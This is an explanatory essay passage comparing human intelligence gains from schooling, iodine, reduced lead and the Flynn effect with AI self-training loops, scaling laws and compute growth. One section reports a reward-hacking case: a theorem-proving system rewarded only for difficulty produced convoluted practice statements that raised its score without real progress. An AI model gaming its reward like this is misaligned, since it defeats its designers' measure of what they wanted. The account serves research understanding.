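Copies of a model also make better control groups than people do. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) asked the same model 889 questions twice before an experiment, and it got the same ones right both times. Any later difference between two versions therefore had to come from their training.

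Brain implants offer much less access. They carry signals into or out of the brain, but they don't rewrite the connections that hold what a person has learned. A cochlear implant turns sound into pulses on the hearing nerve. Other implants record from areas that control movement, and people with paralysis have used them in trials to move a cursor or produce speech. These trials have been small, and most were meant to restore a lost ability rather than raise a healthy person's intelligence. Neuralink's first human implant had 1,024 electrodes, for a brain with 86 billion neurons. Better implants might give people faster access to computers, but the brain would still have to learn in its usual way.

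### Access without understanding

Developers can read every weight in a model without knowing what each one does. A mid-sized model has billions of weights, and a single skill usually depends on many of them. Researchers can sometimes find and change the weights behind one fact, but nobody can write a complex new skill into a network by hand, so developers train the network instead. For each batch of examples, a computer calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the model's errors, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce those errors. Training works even if nobody knows why the new weights are better.

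A model that retrains itself relies on the same procedure. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that a "self-edit" could in theory be any program for changing the system. In practice, models choose only the training data and a few settings, such as how far each step moves the weights. The rule that updates the weights stays fixed.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that sustained self-improvement may require introspection, by which they mean the ability to simulate one's own workings and choose what to change. They think current models can do this only in part. Better introspection would probably help, since a model could then repair a fault directly instead of retraining. But their proofs concern idealised programs that can rewrite every part of themselves, and AI models have improved greatly under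 developers who did not understand the weights either.

### How a self-training loop works

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a loop in which a language model sets its own problems, with no problems or answers from people:

1. The model writes a short program and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program, records the output and discards programs that fail.
3. The model sees part of this record and tries to work out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.
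4. The computer checks the answers by running code.
5. Training makes correct answers and useful problems more likely, and the loop starts again.

The last step is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to repeat whatever earned a high score. To score a problem, the system measures the share s of the model's attempts that succeed:

reward for the problem = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

A problem that the model solves in one of eight attempts scores 0.875, and one that it solves in six of eight scores 0.25. Problems that it always or never solves score zero, because they would teach it little.

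Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on standard programming and mathematics problems:

| Starting model | Weights | Programming score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (general) | 7 billion | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
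| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The gains were large for a system that practised only on its own problems, and the larger coder models gained more overall. Most of the benefit came from practice in solving problems. When the researchers stopped training the general model to propose better ones, its average score fell by only 1.4 points.

### A model that writes its own training data

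*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system that trains a model to write its own training data. The model reads a short passage and lists facts that follow from it. An inner loop trains the model on this list, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. An outer loop trains the model to write more lists like the ones that led to the best answers.

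Each round used 50 passages, with five lists per passage and three training runs per list. These 750 small training runs took about six hours on two high-end chips. After two rounds, the researchers trained the model on 200 new passages, either one at a time or all together, and tested it on 974 questions about them.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
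| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own list, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own list, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model learned to write lists about as useful to it as the ones GPT-4.1 wrote, a much stronger model at the time. The 0.7-point lead with single passages is too small to mean much.

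SEAL also let a smaller model choose its own training settings for visual puzzles from ARC, Chollet's benchmark. Its success rate was 72.5%, compared with 20% before it had learned to choose. But the test used only eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones that the model could solve with the right settings. The model solved all eight when people designed the settings.

SEAL comes closer to recursive self-improvement than ordinary training does, because the model gets better at producing the material that improves it. However, rounds after the second brought diminishing returns.

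### Results from 2026

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, kept a loop improving for much longer. They wanted to prove as many of 3,323 mathematical statements as possible in the proof checker Lean. One copy of a model with 7 billion weights attempted the proofs. For each statement still unproved, a second copy wrote an easier, related statement for practice, and a third copy judged whether the practice statement was relevant and clear. After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the statements than a related model with 671 billion weights did in four attempts at each.

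This comparison favors the small model, which had trained on these same statements and used about 6.3 million attempts, while the large model had about 13,000. A fairer comparison is between the loop and ordinary reinforcement learning on the same small model. Ordinary training never proved 1,346 of the statements. The loop eventually proved almost 10% of those, though with about twice as many attempts.

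A model can also retrain itself for a single problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reports new records on problems in mathematics, programming and biology, for a few hundred dollars per problem. In one case, the model wrote AI chip code that ran up to twice as fast as the previous best. Such a narrow gain could still help AI research, as AlphaEvolve's faster training code did.

Schröder tested whether repeated rounds are better than one large round. A model with 4 billion weights wrote small programs in Lua and predicted what each would print. If it mispredicted a program's output at least once in four attempts, the program went into a training pool with its true output. In each round, the latest model added more programs to the pool, and a new model then trained on the whole pool. Accuracy on 2,340 fresh questions rose from 8.3% to 8.7%, then 13.8%, then 16.7%.

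However, a single round with an equally large pool of examples proposed by the original model reached 14.6%. The remaining 2.1 points could be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from having more checked examples, and the experiment did not show that a better model was also better at improving its successor.

### Does training add ability or draw it out?

Reinforcement learning rewards successes that a model already produces, so it might only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

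chance of solving the problem = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that training has the following effect on two problems, A and B:

| | A, one attempt | B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more reliable on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve B at all.

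Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more when each had tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the lead. The researchers read the original model's answers to 25 very hard but solvable problems and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, extended what a model could solve.

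One cause is that models learn nothing from problems they never solve. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58, so training favours the reasoning that worked. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on training.

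Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by adding a few worked solutions from a stronger model to the training. They used 20 problems at a time, near the limit of what the learner could solve. After up to three rounds, the share of problems the models could solve within 256 attempts had risen by 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A little outside help can therefore make reinforcement learning much more productive, but the most advanced model has no stronger model to learn from.

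In other experiments, models gained new abilities without a teacher. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that a model learned to solve some problems it could not solve at first. It attributes a drop in pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, to overtraining, because the drop tended to be larger when training used problems that the model already solved often. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that training extended what agents could do on tasks that required gathering information in several steps, but not on simpler ones. In a controlled study, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning added ability only if earlier training had left room for it and the problems were hard but within reach.

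Researchers also disagree about whether models can learn to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve chains of three to five problems only if they had already seen chains of two. Models that had not seen them did not improve, even though they could solve each part separately. By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports that practice on the parts let models construct solutions that the original model lacked. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the wider dispute unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on how close the original model is to solving the task.

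I think Yue and colleagues are right that much of the gain is better reliability, but that it would be wrong to treat their result as a fixed ceiling. Reliability is also valuable, because few real tasks have a checker that can pick one good answer from 256. AI systems can also go beyond solutions people have already written down. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-constructed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, a famous open problem, though we can't tell from this example how much reinforcement learning contributed.

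### Do the gains spread to other subjects?

The Absolute Zero models practised only on programs, yet the two Qwen models with 7 billion weights gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues report that models other teams had trained on programming problems written or selected by people gained only 0.65 points on average.

The contrast is partly due to different starting points. Four of the six comparison models started from a version of Qwen that already followed instructions well and scored 37.0 in mathematics. The two that started from the same coder model as Absolute Zero gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still much less than Absolute Zero's 15.2. But the general Absolute Zero model finished only 1.4 points above the instruction-following version of Qwen, at 38.4, so self-play may mostly have drawn out mathematical ability that was already there. In the other direction, training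 on mathematics raised programming scores by an average of 2.0 points.

Programming and mathematics also have much in common, since both require exact steps and careful tracking of quantities. Transfer is weaker when the new task demands a different approach. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on the individual mathematical skills they had practised, but they could rarely combine two of them. On most problems that called for a new strategy, their scores stayed near zero.

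A model may also need some ability before it can teach itself. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained models on logic puzzles with two or three characters and tested them on puzzles with up to eight. A model with 1 billion weights barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%, while one with 4 billion improved by 31% relative to its starting score. The paper suggests that a model must already get about 30% of the answers right before its own judgements are a useful guide.

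Success with one loop does not guarantee success with another. Schröder's method produced no gain on tasks in full software projects or with an agent that had 27 billion weights.

### Forgetting earlier skills

New training can overwrite weights that older skills depend on. When Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. Training on all the passages together reduces this problem but does not stop them from interfering with one another. SEAL's accuracy was 47.0% when the model learned a single passage and 43.8% when it learned 200 together.

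A common remedy is to include the old training data in each new round. Schröder also restarted each round from the original weights. An earlier version of the experiment, which kept training the previous round's model, improved at every step in two of four runs. The new version did so in all four runs on the exam that both versions used. Schröder changed several things at once, though, so restarting may not explain the whole difference.

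Even with this remedy, the third-round models failed 14% to 30% of the questions that their predecessors had answered correctly, although they gained more correct answers than they lost. Some of these losses were noise, because models trained on the same data with different random choices also disagreed on dozens of questions. Developers can always restore an older version, but they lose the new skills unless they keep both models and choose between them for each task.

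### Decay from training on one's own output

A model that learns from its own writing can lose rare knowledge. If a fact appears in 1% of a model's texts and its successor trains on 100 of them, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of the 100 contains the fact. If that happens, later models that train only on their predecessors' texts will not recover it. Errors can build up in the same way. Researchers call this process model collapse, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that even a small share of AI-generated text can cause it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a similar loss of variety in long conversations between language models, which drift towards the same patterns whatever the topic.

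The main remedy is to filter material before training on it. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) varied how much unsuitable material leaked through such a filter. Self-play stayed stable at leak rates up to 20% and collapsed at higher ones.

A filter that keeps out bad problems cannot supply good ones. With a perfect filter, the model learned quickly for about 160 training steps and more slowly until about step 440, then stagnated. By then, fewer than 1% of the problems it proposed were suitable for training, and letting more of them through did not help. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) explains that once a model has used up what it can learn from its own material, further training mostly teaches it to imitate itself. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) concludes that lasting progress requires the amount of learnable information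 to grow with each round. Harder problems from outside are one way to provide that growth.

### Learning to satisfy the scorer

Training raises the score even when the score no longer measures what the designers wanted. Bailey and colleagues saw this when they removed the judge from their theorem-proving system and rewarded practice statements only for being difficult to prove. The statements became long and convoluted. More than 80% had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the original statements, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The model had more provable statements to practise on but made less progress on the ones that mattered.

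With the judge, the practice statements stayed similar to the originals. The estimated long-run success rate was 67.1% with the judge and 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point gain is only slightly larger than the 1.1-point uncertainty in such estimates.

The judge also depended on people. The researchers read practice statements from a long trial run, noted their flaws and wrote instructions for the judge to penalize them. They kept the judge's weights fixed during the experiment but expect that harder problems will need a judge that learns too.

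### How far the human result carries over

Brain training fails to improve skills beyond those practised, and this is partly true of AI training too. A model that practises one narrow kind of puzzle may, like a person, learn tricks that work only on that kind of puzzle. Gains spread more easily between tasks that share methods, such as programming and mathematics, and larger models seem to benefit more. Gains spread least to tasks that require a new strategy.

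But AI developers depend less on transfer than people do. Practising 1,000 different tasks for as long as Thompson's volunteers practised the n-back, about 13 hours each, would take a person more than six years of full-time work. Developers can train on many tasks in parallel, combine what is learned in one model and copy that model, although learning one task may worsen performance on another. Weak transfer means that broad improvement requires more training, but it need not prevent such improvement if performance on each task can be scored reliably.

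Self-training, like the automated search for better designs, should work best where a computer can check the results, as it can in much of AI research. Choosing a research question, or judging whether a surprising result is real, is far harder to score because the answer may take months to emerge or depend on expert opinion. To improve at these tasks, an AI would need either slow, expensive feedback or skills that carry over from tasks that are easier to score, and the experiments so far give little evidence that skills carry over that broadly.

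## Schooling, nutrition and the limits of a better environment

Years in a better environment have done much more than brain training, which does little for skills that people have not practised. Schooling and iodine have raised IQ scores, lower exposure to lead has probably protected them, and average scores in many countries rose for most of the twentieth century. Some of these gains are several times larger than any that drugs have produced in healthy adults.

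### An extra year of school

People with more education score higher on IQ tests, but this alone does not show that school raises intelligence, because children who score well also tend to stay in school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled studies that tried to separate the two explanations. They combined 142 effect sizes from 42 datasets, covering more than 600,000 people, and estimated that an extra year of school raises scores by about 1 to 5 IQ points. The studies used three designs:

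- **Earlier scores.** Researchers test people before their years of schooling diverge and again much later. They then compare people who had the same first score but different amounts of education.
- **Policy changes.** When a government raises the school-leaving age, some people get more schooling for reasons that have nothing to do with their ability. Norway added two years of compulsory school in the 1960s, at different times in different areas. Each extra year raised young men's scores on the military's entrance test by about 3.7 points.
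- **School-entry cutoffs.** A child born just before the cutoff date starts school a year earlier than one born just after it. Researchers estimate how much scores rise with age within each school year, and treat the remaining jump between one year and the next as the effect of school.

| Design | IQ points per extra year | After correction for publication bias | Average age at the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
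| Earlier scores | 1.2 | 1.1 | 63 |
| Policy changes | 2.1 | 1.4 | 48 |
| School-entry cutoffs | 5.2 | 4.2 | 10 |

The cutoff studies give the highest figure partly because they tested children who were still at school, often on what the school had just taught them. The gain was 6.2 points on tests of subjects such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 points on other tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no cutoff study that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood.

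Policy changes mostly affect people who would have left school as soon as the law allowed, so we can learn little from them about how an extra year of school affects everyone else. The studies that controlled for earlier scores often tested people more than 50 years later, and the estimated benefit fell from 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at 83. The policy studies showed no such decline, so it is unclear how much of the benefit people lose as they get older.

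Multiplying these figures by the length of a school career would be a mistake. At 5 points a year, twelve years of school would add 60 points, which is implausible. The benefit of each extra year probably shrinks at some point, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that had tested this.

Some evidence suggests that returns shrink at university. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, reanalysed a British study that had tested people at 10 and again at 34. Because a childhood score is only a rough guide to ability at the start of university, those who went were probably somewhat abler than their scores at 10 suggested, compared with others who had the same scores. The usual method wrongly counts this difference as an effect of university. The adult test also had a ceiling, which hid gains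 among the highest scorers and so biased the estimate in the other direction.

After correcting for both problems, Eriksson and colleagues put the gain at 0.4 points per year of higher education, compared with about 1 point in most earlier studies. The first two years seemed to help more than later ones. The study covers only one group of people, and its adult test measured numeracy, not intelligence as a whole, but the correction applies to every study that relies on a single childhood score.

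### Does school raise general intelligence?

A higher total score could come from better general ability (g) or from a few improved skills. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) compared these explanations using data from 1,091 Scots, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11. At about 70, they took ten tests of reasoning, memory, speed and other abilities. The researchers fitted three statistical models to the results. In the first, education improved g, which raised every score. In the second, it improved both g and some particular skills, and in the third, only particular skills.

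The third model fitted best. Education had direct links to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to remembering a story. It had no clear link to the three that required holding letters, digits or positions in mind. Those three tests resemble the working memory tasks that brain training targets, so years of school seem to improve this capacity about as little as weeks of practice do.

The result is not decisive, because the people who stayed in school longer had chosen to or had families who could afford it, and controlling for one childhood test removes only part of the difference between them and people who left earlier. Its meaning also depends on what g is. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* explains that if g is a single underlying ability, the evidence suggests education does not directly improve it. But g may arise because separate skills help one another develop,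 as vocabulary helps with reading and reading helps with reasoning. Education could then work only through separate skills, and a model with a direct path from school to g would include an effect that does not exist.

*No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, a recent natural experiment comparing thousands of people, also found that extra schooling had no long-term effect on brain structure. School probably gives people knowledge and methods without increasing the brain's basic capacity. That is still valuable, since someone who has learned algebra can solve problems that an equally able person who hasn't learned it cannot.

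### Iodine and lead

The largest gains have come from correcting a deficiency. The thyroid gland needs iodine to make hormones that guide the growth of a child's brain before and after birth. Where the soil contains little iodine, people may not get enough unless they eat food with added iodine, usually salt.

*Benefits of Docosahexaenoic Acid, Folic Acid, Vitamin D and Iodine* describes an analysis of 37 Chinese studies with 12,291 children. Those in areas with enough iodine scored 12.45 IQ points higher than those in severely deficient areas without supplements. The gap was 4.8 points for children who had received iodine during their mothers' pregnancies and after birth. Supplements during pregnancy raised children's scores by an estimated 8.7 points over the scores of children whose mothers remained deficient.

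These comparisons may partly reflect other differences between places, such as poverty. But studies that gave people iodine found a benefit of similar size. *Iodine and Mental Development of Children 5 Years Old and Under* reports an average effect of 0.49 standard deviations, or 7.4 IQ points, and 15 of its 16 results were positive. Supplements taken before or early in pregnancy helped more than later ones. Only two of the ten studies assigned people at random, and only one of those found a significant effect, so the exact figure is uncertain.

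The evidence is much weaker where the iodine deficiency is mild. *Iodine status and supplementation in pregnancy* describes trials in pregnant women with mild to moderate deficiency as inconclusive. It cites an analysis that could combine only two trials that had tested the children's development. Older children may still benefit. In trials from Albania and New Zealand, mildly deficient children aged 10 to 13 got better at pattern puzzles after taking iodine, according to *The role of nutrition in children's neurocognitive development, from pregnancy through childhood*.

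Children do better with less exposure to lead, by contrast. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* combined seven studies that had followed 1,333 children from birth or infancy until they were 5 to 10 years old. After adjusting for other differences between the children, a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 30 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 6.9 IQ points (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 9.4).

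| Rise in blood lead (micrograms per decilitre) | IQ points lost | Points lost per microgram |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 | 0.51 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

The first few micrograms of lead seem to do the most harm. The estimates come from a logarithmic model, in which every doubling of blood lead lowers IQ by the same 1.9 points. A child whose level falls from 20 to 10 therefore benefits as much as one whose level falls from 10 to 5, although the first reduction is twice as large. Cleaning up moderate pollution can still be worthwhile, then, after a country has dealt with the worst of it. The pattern cannot hold all the way to zero, because it would predict unlimited gains.

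Claire Ernhart, who had helped to run one of the seven studies, doubted that lead caused the whole difference. In *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (2006), she objected that the analysis used the blood test taken closest to the IQ test because that blood test had the strongest link with IQ. The link might be stronger partly because of influences the studies had not fully measured, such as the parents' intelligence or the quality of care at home. This is a fair criticism of the precise figures but a weaker reason to doubt that lead does any harm, since lead is a well-established poison for the nervous system.

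### When people already have enough

In a trial from the 1950s, the same supplement worked in one place and failed in another. *How to Make a Young Child Smarter* (Protzko, Aronson and Blair, 2013) reports that researchers gave 2,003 pregnant women thiamine (vitamin B1), vitamin C, a mixture of B vitamins with iron, or a placebo. The women took them daily for the last three months of pregnancy and the first six months of their children's lives.

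At one of the two sites, all three supplements raised the children's IQs. The vitamin B mixture had the largest effect, 0.51 standard deviations or 7.6 points, followed by thiamine at 5.4 points and vitamin C at 3.8. At the other site, none did. The mothers there had eaten significantly better during pregnancy, so their children probably had little to gain. The two sites also differed in how consistently the women took the supplements, and Protzko and colleagues urge extreme caution about the result.

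Iron shows a similar pattern. It can reverse the mental delays of children with anaemia, whose blood carries too little oxygen. But it did not raise the IQs of four-year-olds whose mothers had taken it in pregnancy, and a large trial of iron-enriched formula in Chile did not improve infants' scores.

Fatty acids may be an exception. Protzko and colleagues found that supplements for pregnant women or newborns raised young children's IQs by an average of about 3.5 points. That average came from only four results, one of them negative, and tests of infants showed no benefit.

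### Why gains from early programmes fade

Preschool and other early programmes often raise children's scores, but much of the gain soon disappears, a pattern researchers call fade-out. Watts, Hart and Bailey (2025), in *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?*, analysed 87 randomised trials covering reading, mathematics, general ability, behaviour and other outcomes. The average effect was 0.30 standard deviations at the end of a programme, 0.21 six to twelve months later, and 0.07 after one to two years. Studies that followed children for longer had larger initial effects, so the true decline may be steeper than these averages suggest.

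Early-childhood programmes began with a larger effect, 0.42, which fell to 0.24 within a year. Across all the programmes, Watts and colleagues could predict the effect on a skill six to twelve months later with a simple rule:

later effect = 0.06 + 0.46 × initial effect

A programme that raised IQ by half a standard deviation, or 7.5 points, would therefore be expected to see that gain shrink to 0.29 standard deviations, or about 4 points, within a year. Knowing a programme's length, its target skills or the children's ages hardly improved the prediction. Of 199 initial effects above 0.20 standard deviations, 162 had shrunk by the one-year follow-up.

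One explanation for the fading gains is that the other children catch up. UC Santa Barbara's *The Fadeout Effect* describes the psychologist John Protzko's analysis of 44 trials with 7,584 young children, in which the treated children's IQ scores fell but the control children's did not rise. IQ tests compare children with others of the same age, so the falling scores mean that the treated children developed more slowly than their peers once the programme ended, not that they forgot what they had learned. Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026), in the magazine Education Next, take the stable control scores as evidence that the benefits had not simply spread to the other children.

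Fade-out might also occur because programmes teach children to do well on tests without raising g. Protzko checked this in a trial, with 985 children, of a programme that ran from birth to age three. According to Neuroscience News' *Environmental Intervention Can Temporarily Raise General Intelligence*, the programme raised g at age three but the effect had gone by five, so gains in general ability can fade too.

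Protzko thinks intelligence adapts to the demands a child faces, and falls back when the child moves from a stimulating programme to an ordinary classroom. If so, better schools afterwards should preserve the programme's gains. Bailey, Watts and Hart report mixed evidence. Children from the American preschool programme Head Start kept more of their gains if they later attended better-funded schools. But in an experiment that assigned pupils to classrooms at random, the benefit of a good teacher faded just as much when the next teacher was also good. Good schools may help children who lacked the earlier advantage catch up, which would hide any protection the schools give to earlier gains.

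A permanent change of home seems to have lasting effects. *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations* compared adopted Swedish children with their siblings who were not adopted. The adopted boys scored higher on cognitive tests at 18. This fits Protzko's explanation, since adoption changes a child's surroundings for many years. However, families do not choose at random which child to give up for adoption.

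### Benefits that outlast the IQ gain

The Perry Preschool Project in Michigan gave poor Black children aged 3 and 4 two years of morning classes and home visits. By age 10, their IQs were no higher than the control group's, though they did better on school achievement tests. At 40, they had higher incomes, were more likely to have finished high school and had committed fewer crimes, according to *Reducing Racial Inequities in Health*.

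Perry was unusually successful. Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, analysed 29 programmes that had followed children into adulthood. When they averaged the results within each programme, the effect fell from 0.14 standard deviations when the programmes ended to 0.06 after one to two years, and was 0.04 in adulthood. Even an effect of 0.05 corresponds to about 3 percentage points more young people going to college. The adult benefits were about as large as what remained after fade-out, so the effects need not have vanished and then returned.

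Nobody knows exactly how the benefits last. Bailey, Watts and Hart found that gains in motivation, self-control and social skills faded about as quickly as gains in cognitive skills, which counts against the popular theory that programmes improve them permanently. They suspect that many small effects add up, as when a child who learns to read early comes to enjoy books and gets on better with teachers. The lasting benefits may matter more to someone's life than a few IQ points, but they are not evidence of a lasting rise in intelligence, and only one of the 29 programmes had targeted cognitive skills alone.

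### The Flynn effect

The biggest rise in test scores happened without any programme to raise them. The researcher James Flynn documented that average IQ had been rising by about 3 points a decade in many countries. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* reports gains of 7 or 8 points a decade in some nations.

This rise is easy to miss because test makers reset the average score to 100 whenever they publish a new version. Researchers can detect it by giving the same people both an old and a new version. Most score lower on the new one because it compares them with a more recent group that performed better. Researchers can also give the same test to children born in different years.

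In *To g or Not to g?*, Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) used both methods to analyze the scores of 1,187 twins from the Louisville, Kentucky, area, tested between 1957 and 1999. Overall IQ rose by 3.05 points a decade. If the whole rise had come from g, each of the eleven subtests should have risen in proportion to how strongly it reflects g, but eight did not. Visual puzzles and a speed test tended to rise more than expected, while vocabulary and general knowledge rose less.

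Some psychologists call such gains "hollow", meaning that people became better at certain tests but not more intelligent. Giangrande and colleagues reply that g, the general factor, is a statistical summary and not intelligence, and that the harm from a brain injury is real even when it does not follow the pattern of g. They suggest that modern life rewards specialising, which would raise some abilities more than others. In their model, g also rose clearly, although the model as a whole fitted the data poorly. In Austria, scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different tests weakened, according to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*.

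The gains in test scores probably reflect both real improvements and greater familiarity with abstract puzzles. At 3 points a decade, the average person of a century ago would score 70 on today's tests, around the usual threshold for an intellectual disability. People at the time ran farms, businesses and governments, so it is hard to believe their general ability was that low. But schooling and nutrition have known benefits, so at least part of the rise is probably real.

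Genes cannot have changed fast enough to explain the effect. The usual explanations are better nutrition around birth, better medical care and better schooling, though researchers disagree on how much each contributed.

The rise has since slowed or stopped in several rich countries. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* cites reports of slower gains in the United States, no change in Australia, and falling scores in Norway, Austria and some American data. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* found that German students' pattern-reasoning scores fell by about 5 IQ points between 2012 and 2022. Most of the drop had happened by 2018, so the pandemic cannot be the main cause. A flaw in the test is also an unlikely explanation, because it measured the same ability in the same way each time. However, the test covered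 only one kind of reasoning.

### Shortages and diminishing returns

In most of this record, a better environment raises scores most when it supplies something that people lacked, and further improvements of the same kind add less. Iodine helps most where the deficiency is severe, vitamins worked at the site with poorer diets, and later years of university seem to add less than earlier ones. Similarly, *How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes* notes that recent programmes often show smaller benefits when the control children also attend a preschool.

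Saturation could explain why the Flynn effect slowed. Once nearly every child eats well and finishes school, nutrition and schooling can do little more to raise scores. Saturation does not explain why scores would fall, which would require something to get worse or people to practise different skills.

Schooling fits the pattern less neatly than nutrition does. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that school raised working memory, knowledge and reasoning scores. The benefit was about the same for children from richer and poorer families, and for children with more and fewer of the gene variants linked to higher scores. School therefore does more than make up for a disadvantage at home. But all of these children may still have lacked something that school provides, because no home teaches everything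 a school does.

Each of these limits applies to one input, not to the environment as a whole. A child with enough iodine may still benefit from less lead or more school, and the Flynn effect may have lasted so long because several things improved one after another. Countries that have already made those improvements would have to find another scarce input, and it is not clear what that would be.

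## More compute as a route to better AI

Food, iodine and schooling help a brain to develop, but people who already have enough of them gain little from more, and nobody can buy extra neurons. By contrast, AI developers can buy more compute every year, and so far this has kept making models better. But AI systems can rewrite software much faster than anyone can build data centres, so the pace of self-improvement depends partly on how far better software can make up for a shortage of chips.

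### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the compute used to train it. Developers train several small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to predict how a larger model will perform before they train it. Performance usually improves smoothly as compute grows, but each equal improvement takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one.

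The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a sense of the cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that

gain in points = 6.5 × ln(new training compute / old training compute)

Ten times the compute therefore adds about 15 points. That is close to the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, though better methods also contributed. If one model costs $100 million to train, a model that scores 15 points higher costs $1 billion at the same prices and with the same methods. A training run that adds another 15 points costs $10 billion, and one that adds 15 more costs $100 billion.

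Whether these are poor returns depends on the measure, as it does with chess ratings. METR's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that an AI completes with 50% success. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same training methods. Each tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same factor, over a range of about four orders of magnitude. By this measure, ability grows exponentially when compute does.

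Two model families are not much evidence, and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The gains also levelled off somewhat in the largest models. This may be because Llama models of every size were trained on the same amount of text, since correcting for that improved the fit. Genewein and colleagues add that scaling laws have predicted performance well over a limited range, but simple versions sometimes fail.

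### What developers spend and what holds them back

OpenAI's chips drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the company's computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill was $433 million in 2023, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts it at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

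The computing power that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a peak of roughly sixfold in 2023, Epoch AI reports. Part of this growth comes from better chips, which deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year. The rest comes from higher spending, which cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely.

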